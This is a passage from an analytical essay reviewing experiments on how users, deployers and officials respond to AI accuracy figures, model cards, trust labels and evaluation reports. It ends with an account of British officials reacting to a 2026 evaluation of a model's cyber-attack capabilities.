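$$V = \sum_k q_k \max(a_k, h_k) - \max\Big(\sum_k q_k a_k,\ \sum_k q_k h_k\Big).$$

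For the list of 20 weak questions in the earlier example, $V$ is 0.87 minus 0.80, or 7 more correct answers in 100. If the AI had instead got 75 percent of those questions and 81.25 percent of the rest right, its overall score would still be 80 percent, but the breakdown would not help the user. She gets 65 percent of either kind right, so she should follow the AI on both. A table of scores by subject therefore helps a user only if the AI is worse than she is on some subjects and better on others.

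Behzad and colleagues tested such a breakdown in their income experiment. They trained a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no rules, to predict where the main AI would be wrong. The tree sorted the people in the census data into groups with similar features. For each person, participants in one condition saw the AI's prediction, its overall accuracy of 80 percent and its accuracy for similar people. Participants in another condition saw the AI's confidence in each prediction.

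| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Census details only | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction as well | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. They also scored slightly above the 80 percent they would have got by always following the AI, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. But Behzad and colleagues recruited the people without an AI separately, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also didn't report a direct test of whether people scored higher with the extra figures than with predictions alone.

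The figures helped people avoid some of the AI's errors but made them more likely to follow others. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 paid cases, which the researchers had chosen so that the extra figure was suitably low for four of the errors and misleadingly high for the other four. People who saw the accuracy for similar people had 45 percent lower odds of following the AI into the four errors with low figures than people who saw only predictions, but 88 percent higher odds of following it into the other four. For people who saw the AI's confidence, the odds were 39 percent lower for the errors with low figures and nearly three times as high for those with high figures.

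Following the AI when it is wrong isn't necessarily a bad decision, which is why Guo and colleagues objected to scoring reliance in hindsight. The harm comes from figures that are too high for the case at hand. The researchers set the mix of helpful and misleading figures, so the 2.5-point advantage over showing predictions alone can't be taken as an estimate for a real system. Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing accuracy for similar people calibrated trust slightly better than showing the AI's confidence. However, the two groups didn't differ significantly when the AI was wrong, and the average scores favor the group shown the AI's confidence.

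The groups that had an AI did not differ significantly in how they rated their trust in it or their understanding of it, so a survey alone would not have detected the effect on their behaviour.

A developer can publish accuracy by kind of case in a system card, whereas the AI's confidence in an answer has to appear with that answer. Accuracy by kind of case was still easier to use in this experiment than it would be in a document, because the software decided which group each person belonged to, displayed the right figure as participants made each decision, and told them after every case whether they had been right. Someone who reads a system card has to remember the breakdown and recognise which kind of case she has.

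Plain descriptions of where an AI tends to fail, like those Cabrera and colleagues tested, may make that recognition easier. The clinic manager could act more easily on "often wrong on children's doses" than on a score for a cluster of statistically similar notes. She could also ask the supplier to display the tested error rate beside each dose in a draft, so that her doctors wouldn't need to read the card first.

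## Full reports against short summaries

An error rate beside each dose would help the doctors, but the clinic manager still has to choose a system, and she can read either the full system card or a shorter version. The full card contains more relevant facts, which should help her, but it also takes longer to read, which may not. If an experiment changes both at once, researchers can't tell which made the difference. Erlei and colleagues varied the facts but kept everything short enough to read in seconds. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, mainly varied the length, giving people much the same facts in a long report and on a compact card.

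### A market with hidden bad systems

Erlei and colleagues recruited 330 people online and asked each to make 30 decisions. Ten were about whether a patch of skin in a photograph looked cancerous, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For every decision, participants could answer themselves or hand the question to one of ten simulated AI systems, without seeing its answer first. A correct answer earned 30 coins and a wrong one nothing.

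Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and the researchers didn't tell participants how many. After each decision, participants learned whether the answer was correct. The researchers then replaced all ten systems with a new set that had the same mix of good and bad, so nobody could find a good system and keep using it.

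Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others could also see an accuracy score, representing a system's results in outside tests. Another group saw the score and a rating of the data behind the system, representing how well its test results would carry over to new cases. All good systems scored around 90 percent. Two thirds of the bad ones scored around 65 percent, but the rest scored as high as the good ones, and only the data rating distinguished them. A clinic has the same problem when a model does well on exam questions but badly on the clinic's own notes.

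### What one score is worth

Consider the market with six bad systems. All four good systems have high scores, and so do two of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, which gives the chance that a system is good once its score is known, someone who picks a high-scoring system gets a good one with probability

$$\Pr(\text{good} \mid \text{high score}) = \frac{0.4 \times 1}{0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

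A good system earns 27 coins per decision on average (90 percent of 30), and a bad one earns 4.5. From earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues assumed that people would get about 55 percent right on their own, which is worth 16.5 coins. The expected gain from handing a decision to a high-scoring system is therefore

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 27 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 4.5 - 16.5 = 3 \text{ coins}.$$

Without scores, a participant can only pick a system at random, which gives her a good one with probability 0.4. Her expected gain from delegating is then 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 − 16.5 = −3 coins. Delegating becomes worthwhile for the average person once she sees a score rather than only names.

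In principle, participants could also use the scores to calculate how many systems are bad. Four of the ten have low scores, and every low-scoring system is bad. If a third of bad systems score high, those four must be the other two thirds, so six systems are bad. Few participants can have worked this out, but they didn't need to in order to choose a system, because a high-scoring one was always more likely to be good.

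The data rating would be worth even more than the score in this market, since it identifies the good systems with certainty.

| What the person knows | Best choice | Expected coins per decision |
|---|---|---|
| That six of the ten systems are bad | Answer herself | 16.5 |
| Also each system's score | Pick any high-scoring system | 19.5 |
| Also each system's data rating | Pick a good system | 27 |

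The score adds 3 coins to what a buyer could gain, and the data rating adds another 7.5. A summary with only the score would be useful, but it would leave out most of that gain.

### How people used the score

The score had no significant effect on how often people delegated. It did change which systems they picked.

| Bad systems out of ten | What people saw | Extra coins per ten decisions, compared with names only | Odds of picking a bad system when delegating |
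|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Score | 36.4 | 91% lower |
| 6 | Score | 23.8 | 60% lower |
| 9 | Score | 8.0 (not significant) | 55% lower |
| 9 | Score and data rating | 91.4 | More than 99% lower |

The score was worth about 1.2 more correct answers in ten when few systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were, at 30 coins per correct answer. Erlei and colleagues say this benefit was enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems.

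People got most of the benefit they could from the score, given how often they delegated. In the market with six bad systems, they delegated about 48 percent of decisions. At that rate, always picking a high-scoring system instead of a random one would add about 29 coins per ten decisions, and they gained 24. They did much better than people in most of the experiments that showed one AI's accuracy and had participants decide whether to follow it. This is probably because choosing among ten systems only requires spotting a higher number, while choosing between a system and oneself requires an accurate idea of one's own ability, which people often lack, as Bhattacharya and colleagues found with the game-show transcripts.

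Here too, people who would have earned more by answering themselves were no more likely to do so when they saw scores than when they saw only names. The evidence that scores left overall delegation unchanged is weaker. With three bad systems, the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of a third in the odds of delegating to odds nearly five times as high.

When nine systems were bad, only one of the four high-scoring systems was good, so the average participant would have done best to ignore them all. Participants still handed over about a third of their decisions to the systems. They underestimated how many systems were bad, and their estimates barely improved over 30 rounds, even though they learned immediately whether each answer was right.

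### Gains that fully informed people left unused

In the market with nine bad systems, people who saw the data rating earned 83 more coins per ten decisions than people who saw only the score, or almost three more correct answers. They could see which system was good, and when they delegated, they almost always picked it.

Participants delegated only 57.7 percent of their decisions. By Erlei and colleagues' estimate, they earned an average of 147 coins less than if they had delegated everything. That is about five fewer correct answers over 30 decisions, which implies that participants were right on only around half of the decisions they made themselves. The researchers suggest that participants were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the systems, but didn't measure any of these.

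People who saw both facts delegated more and earned far more than people who saw only names, so this result doesn't show that fuller disclosure does harm. The finding also comes from just 30 people in a single condition, which the researchers kept small because they expected almost everyone in it to delegate every time and included it only as a benchmark.

Erlei and colleagues nevertheless argue for shorter disclosure. People who saw only scores in the market with three bad systems earned about as much as fully informed people in the market with nine, which the researchers take as evidence that disclosure should be designed "for actionability rather than completeness". But the comparison seems to support fuller disclosure. The second fact must have been very valuable if it let people do equally well with three times as many bad systems. Where the researchers tested both kinds of disclosure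 in the same market, people did much better with the fuller one.

The value of the data rating depended on how bad the bad systems were. These are yes-or-no questions, so a system that is right 15 percent of the time does much worse than a coin toss. A real model with an inflated benchmark score might instead drop from 90 percent to 70 percent on a clinic's notes. If the two high-scoring bad systems had been right 70 percent of the time, picking a high-scoring system at random would have earned 25 coins per decision, and the data rating could have added only 2 coins instead of 7.5.

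The market was also more orderly than a real one. Every system had a score from the same kind of test, a low score always meant a bad system, and no seller could choose to disclose nothing, so the experiment doesn't test the economists' prediction that sellers will disclose even when no law requires it. Finally, "full" disclosure consisted of two ratings that people could read by moving the mouse over a system's name, which is shorter than any system card. The experiment is good evidence that leaving out a relevant fact harms users, but it provides little evidence about whether people can find that fact in a long document.

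### The same facts on a card

Bogucka and colleagues tested length more directly by comparing a short card with a full report. Both were impact assessments, which describe a particular use of AI, its likely benefits and harms, and what the organisation behind it is doing about the harms. The card starts with the system's purpose and its risk class under the EU's AI Act. Below these, one table pairs each risk with a remedy and shows who the risk affects, and another lists the data the system uses and the accuracy of its models. The card ends with contact details and certificates. The report covers the same topics in more descriptive prose, modelled on published assessments.

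The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each used the card for one invented system and the report for another. One system recognised supermarket customers by their faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the supermarket's car park. After reading, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, while members of the public wrote to the organisation using the system.

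| Readers | Email quality with report (1 to 5) | Email quality with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. Their emails scored 1.2 points higher overall on a five-point scale, which is a large difference. Members of the public who read the card even scored higher than compliance experts who read the report.

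Two of the researchers rated every email for context, recommendation, risks, mitigations and clarity, without knowing which document its writer had used. They agreed 85 percent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. A vague email that could have been about any AI system got a 1. To get a 5, an email had to be specific to the system, make a clear recommendation and support it with a variety of arguments about things like risks, data, benefits and mitigations.

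The raters didn't judge whether the recommendation was right. Suppose one person opposes the checkout only because customers can't change their faces after a data leak, while another mentions something from every part of the card and recommends the system. The second email would probably score higher, even if the first raised the objection that should decide the matter. The card's headings also resemble the scoring criteria, so people who followed its layout would have scored well. It's safer to conclude that the card helped people find and use what the document contained than that it improved their recommendations. That help is still valuable, because people need to find the relevant facts before they can use them in a decision.

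The experiment also can't separate the effects of brevity and layout. The card was shorter than the report, but it also had tables where the report had dense text, and some participants complained that the report lacked visual elements. Like the drug facts box, the card might work mainly because readers can see where to look. If so, a longer document with equally good tables could do almost as well. The researchers had also refined the card through three focus groups and several rounds of revision, so they compared a polished summary with an ordinary report.

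Among members of the public, 70 percent preferred the card to the report, compared with 58 percent of developers and 58 percent of compliance experts. One member of the public objected to details in the report that seemed irrelevant to them, such as which datasets the models had learned from. A compliance expert preferred the report for this thoroughness, and a developer suspected that the card left something out because it was so simple.

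That suspicion may be fairly common. Bogucka and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Bracamonte and colleagues showed non-experts longer and shorter model cards. People found the longer cards harder to understand, but they rated the AI as slightly less trustworthy when they saw the short version. Readers may take length as a sign that a developer has been careful or has nothing to hide. A developer who wants trust would then have a reason to publish a long card even if fewer people understood it. That would be a version of the effect critics of disclosure fear, and it would occur without any extra warnings.

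### Which facts patients respond to

One way to choose what goes in a summary is to find out which facts people respond to. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues showed 340 American patients 16 pairs of labels for an invented smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. The labels in each pair differed in up to eight respects. For each pair, patients said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

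| Change to the label | Effect on trust (percentage points) | Effect on willingness to use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval mentioned | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High accuracy instead of low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Checks by the patient's doctor mentioned | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Advantage over usual care mentioned | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data sharing only if patients opt in, instead of unless they opt out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
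| Endorsement by medical experts mentioned | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| External validation instead of internal | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Proactive safety audits instead of reactive ones | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Each figure is the average change in the chance that patients picked a device. Only the effects of the safety audits were too small to distinguish from zero.

The label always included safety information, which varied only in whether the company looked for problems in advance or dealt with them as they arose. By contrast, the label either mentioned regulatory approval or left it out. Leaving out safety might have put patients off as much as leaving out approval did, so the table isn't a fair ranking of topics and doesn't show that patients don't care about safety.

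The weak response to external validation is more worrying. A developer validates a device internally by testing it on data like those it was built with, and externally by testing it on other patients. External validation serves roughly the same purpose as the data rating in the market experiment, which was to show whether a good score would hold up in new cases. In that market, knowing this was worth far more than knowing the score alone. Patients may not have known what the difference between the two kinds of validation meant. In a second part of the study, participants rated the label as easy to understand about 84 percent of the time, but people can find the wording easy without seeing why the type of validation matters.

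A label limited to what influenced patients most would keep regulatory approval and drop the information readers need to judge how far to trust the accuracy figure. A better label might combine that information with the accuracy figure, for example by reporting only the accuracy the device achieved on outside patients.

High accuracy on the label raised willingness to use the device by 21.4 points among patients with high health literacy but by only 7.7 points among those with low health literacy. The gap between patients with strong and weak number skills was similar (19.4 versus 9.8 points). Over three quarters of the participants had a university degree, and all of them had volunteered for a health research registry, so people who make little use of the accuracy figure are presumably more common in the general public.

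In the second part of the study, patients rated labels one at a time. They didn't find labels that mentioned approval, endorsement, doctors' checks or added value significantly harder to read or more demanding than labels without them. This suggests that a short label has room for a few more facts, but the result doesn't show how many.

### Traffic lights

The shortest summary is a single grade. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German speakers invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Most products had a red, yellow or green light, and the rest had none. Participants understood the light as showing how well the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. They trusted products with better grades more, found them more acceptable, were more inclined to use them and were willing to pay more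 for them. The grade didn't affect how they later rated the brand.

*Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025), an earlier study of 102 people, used similar labels for data security and privacy alone and found the same pattern for trust and price. It also compared the lights with worded labels, which led to higher trust and less anxiety, while people would pay more for a better grade when lights showed it. Pfeuffer recommends worded labels for increasing trust. That is a strange aim, because a label should also warn people off bad products and raise trust only when the product deserves it.

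Pfeuffer concludes from the later experiment that the lights effectively communicated differences in trustworthiness. The lights did change participants' opinions, but they were assigned at random to imaginary products, so no participant could be right or wrong to trust one. Participants also relied on the grade without knowing what a product had to do to earn a green light or how the seven criteria combined into one grade. A lenient grade, or one that a company had paid for, might have affected them just as much. Because a grade changes opinions so easily, there is reason to be careful about who awards it.

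In both studies, people rated products without a label about the same as products with the middle grade. Pfeuffer calls this a bias and argues that it shows labels should be compulsory. In the later experiment, however, the middle grade was a sensible guess about an unlabelled product, because red, yellow and green appeared equally often and participants had no reason to think that a company had hidden a bad grade.

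That guess would be a bad one if labels were voluntary and companies could leave off a red light. Buyers might still make it, as the disclosure game of Jin and colleagues suggests. To test this with these labels, a study would have to tell participants that companies choose whether to display their grade.

People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI responded more strongly to grades, trusting green products more and red products less than other participants did. Pfeuffer warns that this may be partly an artefact, because people who give low ratings to begin with can't go much lower for a red light. But among the American patients, too, those best able to use information responded to it most.

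The patient study and both traffic-light studies measured trust and intention. None of them gave participants a choice with a correct answer, so they can't show whether labels help people choose better products. Of these studies, only the market experiment included such a choice, and its "label" was a number on a known scale.

### A short page with the full report behind it

A layered format gives readers a summary first, then the details if they want them. The impact assessment card has a code that readers can scan to reach the full report. Erlei and colleagues suggest interfaces that reveal more information step by step and show the most important facts next to the point where people decide.

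Layering suits a document with very different readers. In the market with six bad systems, a person who knew the scores could gain 7.5 coins per decision by looking up the data ratings. That might not justify fifteen minutes of reading for a single decision, but someone choosing a system for a thousand decisions would gain 7,500 coins from the same reading. The second page could therefore be worth reading for the clinic manager, whose choice affects many decisions, but not for a patient with one question. Auditors and journalists would still get the full report, which matters to those who expect disclosure to work mainly through experts.

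Even with this format, someone has to decide what comes first. A developer who writes the summary can put a good exam score on the first page and the dose errors on page 60, where few buyers will see them. Erlei and colleagues recommend standard templates to prevent such selective reporting. A template could also require the first page to include any result from the full report that is much worse than the headline score. The clinic manager would then know when she needs to read further, which she couldn't tell from a link alone.

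None of these experiments tested whether people given a summary open the full report. Bogucka and colleagues compared the card with the report but didn't test them together. If hardly anyone scans the code, most readers will see only the summary, and the full report's availability will mainly reassure them. That reassurance might remove the slight distrust of short cards that Bracamonte and colleagues found, without making anyone better informed.

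Crisan and colleagues studied interactive model cards, which let people look through the documentation and try the model itself. They interviewed 30 people, who thought aloud as they used standard and interactive cards. Some were experts in machine learning, language technology or AI ethics, and the others were analysts who used such models at work without specialist training. The researchers concluded that interactivity and careful design, including plain language, visual cues and warnings, could help non-experts find their way around a model. The study didn't measure whether anyone went on to make a better choice.

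Unlike a written summary, trying a model would let the clinic manager test it on notes like her own, so she wouldn't have to wonder whether an exam score applies to them. But she might try too few notes. If the system misstates a dose in one note out of 50, she has an 82 percent chance of seeing no wrong dose in ten notes, and a 13 percent chance of seeing none in 100. In the speed-dating experiment, people gave a stated accuracy score much less weight once they had watched the model handle 20 cases. Ten notes without a wrong dose could likewise lead her to disregard a well-measured error rate on the same card, unless the card also showed how many notes she would have to try before an error-free run meant much.

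## How deployers and policymakers have used evaluation results

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave people a score or a document and recorded how they responded. Deployers and officials have to find the information themselves and weigh it against costs and politics. Studies of their decisions are therefore closer to real life but harder to interpret, since the right decision is rarely known.

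### More downloads after a better card

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models for others to download. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only about 43 percent (32,111) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of all downloads.

Most of the model cards left out information that would help someone choose a model. About 74 percent had a section on training, but only 17 percent had one on limitations and 15 percent had one on evaluation. By the researchers' automated count, just over a quarter of the evaluation sections discussed results, which would be about 4 percent of all cards. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were better, with 47 having an evaluation section and 39 discussing limitations.

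Good model cards may attract users, or successful developers may have more time to write them. To find out, Liang and colleagues ran a trial in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards, averaging about 600 words, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

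| Batch | Models given a card | Change in their downloads | Change in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% | Not significant |

The rise in downloads for the second batch is statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10.6 to 47.5 percent, but the first batch shows no effect. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This seems unlikely, because they added the two batches only a week apart, and Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both. Across all 42 models, downloads rose by an average of about 12 percent, almost entirely because of the 16 models in the second batch.

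Even a reliable rise in downloads wouldn't show that people chose better models. Suppose an accurate translation model and a poor one each get 100 downloads a week. If new cards raise both to 129, total downloads rise by 29 percent and more people end up with the poor model. If honest cards instead raise the accurate model to 150 and cut the poor one to 70, the total rises by only 10 percent, but a larger share of downloads goes to the accurate model. The researchers would have had to compare changes in downloads between good and bad models to tell these cases apart.

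The new cards also covered much more than test results. A model card typically explains how to run the model, which alone could increase downloads. People who download models from Hugging Face mostly have some technical training, so the trial is weak evidence about buyers like the clinic manager.

Scores may have become easier to find since then. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that more than 90 percent of a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards included evaluation metrics, though only about 20 percent covered interpretability, or how well people can explain the model's outputs. The two studies chose and scored their cards differently, so the jump from 15 percent to 90 percent probably overstates the change.

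### Low scores count for more than high ones

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States about how they use benchmarks at work. Eight worked on products, eight on research and three on policy. They included a nurse and a venture capitalist, but most were engineers or scientists.

People in research, product and policy roles all used benchmarks to compare models, and a poor score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it approved. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. In research, beating the previous best score was often enough for success. People in product and policy roles wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use, and generally felt they couldn't learn this from benchmarks. A senior engineer compared a benchmark score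 to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people.

A buyer can reasonably treat a low score as more informative than a high one. Suppose half the systems on the market would work well in the clinic manager's practice. Of these, 95 percent pass a medical exam benchmark, but so do 70 percent of the systems that would work badly. If a system fails, the chance that it would suit her drops from 50 percent to 14 percent. If it passes, the chance rises only to 58 percent. A benchmark that most bad systems can pass is useful for making a shortlist but of little use for choosing which system on it to buy.

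Some of the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed built their own tests around the task they cared about. One company skipped benchmarks and had people check its models' output, because the improvements it wanted were too subtle for an automated score to capture. A doctoral student working on medical AI said that scores on multiple-choice questions didn't reflect how models performed in clinical settings. Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools at an American hospital, none of which performed as well as its accuracy against experts' labels had suggested.

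These accounts are self-reported and come from a small group recruited partly through personal contacts. They also partly conflict. A software developer said he had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product because of a benchmark, while another interviewee worried about colleagues who wanted to do so. Still, the interviews suggest that published scores are not enough for deployers. If engineers feel they have to run their own tests before trusting a score, a clinic without engineers needs someone to run those tests for it.

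### Mayors who heard the evidence

The main experiments on officials used evaluations of public programmes, such as preschools and tax letters, so they apply to AI evaluations only by analogy. But they show whether officials want evidence and act on it.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments in Brazil for *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). In the first, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then buy the result of a real study with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Officials who saw the result moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further when the study had a large sample. But about a quarter didn't change their estimates.

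The second experiment measured what mayors did. Several trials have found that reminder letters, which are cheap to send, get more people to pay their taxes. At a convention attended by 1,818 mayors, the researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about these trials. About 38 percent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality was sending them by 10 percentage points, compared with 32 percent in the control group.

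This study is unusually strong evidence that research can change policy, because it measured real decisions more than a year later. But most of the invited mayors didn't attend. If the invitation affected only the mayors who attended, it raised adoption by about 4 percentage points among everyone invited. Publishing a report on a website without inviting anyone to hear about it would presumably do less.

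The session may also have worked for reasons other than the evidence. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may not have known such letters existed, and that a plain recommendation might have been just as effective. They doubt that the session merely reminded mayors to collect taxes, since it had no effect on the use of financial incentives for paying them. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports that the mayors also received template letters, so they had evidence for a cheap policy and almost everything they needed to carry it out. The next step is less obvious for an official who reads that a model can help write malicious software.

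### Large effects crowd out the quality of the test

Officials may act on evidence without noticing how weak it is. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 American local government employees tables comparing two invented programmes. Each table had 15 rows, covering each programme's effect and cost, the political situation and how the programme was tested. The researchers varied the contents at random and asked participants which programme, if any, they would recommend.

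| Change to the table | Effect on the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 |
| Favourable politics instead of unfavourable | 8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high | 5.7 |
| Existing processes make the programme easy to run | 5.4 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 |
| Sample of 5,000 people instead of 20 | 3.2 |
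| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | 2.2 (not significant) |

Participants gave a large effect about the same weight whether it came from a randomised experiment or from focus groups. In what Spohn and colleagues call a halo effect, they also rated studies with large effects as more rigorous than studies that found nothing (*d* = 0.33), although the size of the effect had no bearing on how well a study was done.

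The Brazilian officials had cared about sample size, while the Americans hardly did, which may be because the Americans had more to read. Hjort and colleagues described each study by only its location and sample size, so the sample size stood out. In the American tables it was one of 15 rows. If so, a note on page 90 of a system card that a test had only ten runs won't do much to temper an alarming result on page 3.

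Participants were also over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave that effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. AI developers face a similar choice when they report evaluation results. If a new model succeeds at an attack in 3 percent of attempts and the old one succeeded in 1 percent, the developer can truthfully report a rise of 200 percent or of 2 percentage points.

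The participants weren't typical of the officials who regulate AI. Fewer than 1 percent of the employees who received the survey by email took part, and only 2.5 percent of participants held elected office. The programmes were also imaginary, so bad recommendations had no real consequences.

### How far a result should move an official

Vivalt and Coville measured how far officials' beliefs depart from what statistics would recommend. A person who weighs evidence correctly revises an estimate $\mu$ after seeing a result $Y$ according to

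$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{old}} + k\,(Y - \mu_{\text{old}}), \qquad k = \frac{v_{\text{old}}^2}{v_{\text{old}}^2 + v_Y^2},$$

where $v_{\text{old}}$ is her uncertainty about her own estimate and $v_Y$ is the uncertainty of the study, both as standard deviations. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 points, with an uncertainty of 1, and a study then finds an increase of 4 points. If the study's uncertainty is 0.5, *k* is 0.8 and she should now expect 3.6 points. If it is 2, *k* is only 0.2 and she should expect 2.4.

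One study surveyed 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff or researchers. Participants first indicated how likely they thought various effects were. They then saw hypothetical results that included one well above or below what they expected, with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none.

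People paid too little attention to the width of the interval and revised their views more for good news than for bad. In this experiment, the two biases together could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than the evidence justified, with a range of plausible values 31 percent too narrow. Policymakers and researchers didn't differ significantly in these biases, but policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain about the programmes, despite being less familiar with them.

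It's unclear what counts as good news in an AI safety evaluation. A legislator who wants to promote the industry may welcome a finding of low risk, while one who already supports regulation may welcome a finding of high risk. The finding about neglect of uncertainty applies more easily to AI evaluations, because many of them involve only a few attempts. In a further test, Vivalt and Coville found that people took precision into account better when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. An evaluator could therefore report "3 of 10 attempts" rather than an interval.

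### Programmes that do ten times as much good

Officials may also understand a result but fail to adjust their response to its size. Toma and Bell's *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2022) asked American federal employees the most they would pay from their department's budget for each of six invented programmes. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted and whether they affected final or only intermediate outcomes. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* reports a sample of 192 employees from 22 agencies.

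The researchers measured sensitivity as an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in a programme's judged value when its impact rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of $\varepsilon$, a programme with ten times the impact is valued $10^{\varepsilon}$ times as highly, which is ten times as highly if the elasticity is 1.

| Who judged, and how | Elasticity | Value placed on ten times the impact |
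|---|---|---|
| Officials, one programme at a time | 0.33 | 2.1 times as high |
| Officials, with annual cost per person worked out | 0.53 | 3.4 times as high |
| Officials, two programmes side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times as high |
| Public, one programme at a time | 0.21 | 1.6 times as high |
| Public, with one of the two aids | 0.42 | 2.6 times as high |

An elasticity below 1 can be reasonable, since an official may get some credit for launching a programme of any size. But the cost calculator added no information to what was already on the screen, so people who valued programmes differently when they had it must have found the original task hard. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that officials who had made similar assessments in their jobs were more sensitive to impact, while experience with evaluation made no such difference. This suggests that officials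 benefit more from familiarity with the decision than with the tests.

Comparing programmes side by side helped for much the same reason that scores helped people choose among ten AI systems in Erlei and colleagues' market. Evaluators can make AI results easier to judge by reporting the previous model's results next to the new one's. The cost calculator is harder to reproduce for AI because there is no agreed way to convert a model's success rate in a simulated attack into expected damage per year. Without one, officials can see that a model is more capable but not how much more they should spend on protection.

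### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

British officials faced that problem in April 2026. On 7 April, the developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers could use this skill as easily as defenders. The card is more than 240 pages long and its cybersecurity chapter takes up only about seven, but the abstract announces the decision to withhold the model.

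Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access for defensive work. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco were among those that could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). According to a footnote in the card, Anthropic's safety policy didn't require it to hold the model back.

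The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, soon published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Testers gave the model exercises in which it had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Testers also had it carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

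Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the result shows that Mythos Preview can finish the attack but not how reliably. The AI Security Institute also disclosed that, unlike a real company, the simulation had no security staff fighting back, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers therefore couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial network.

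On 15 April two British ministers warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new AI models are becoming able to do work that once required rare expertise. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the ministers cited the institute's finding that Mythos was better at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before. A week later Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services. It cited both the institute's evaluation and the ministers' letter, and urged the operators to keep investing in cyber defence.

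Within about two weeks of the model's announcement, at least two sets of officials wrote letters and publicly gave an AI evaluation as a reason for doing so. Evidence that the letters worked would have to come from the businesses, such as how quickly they installed security updates before and after the letters.

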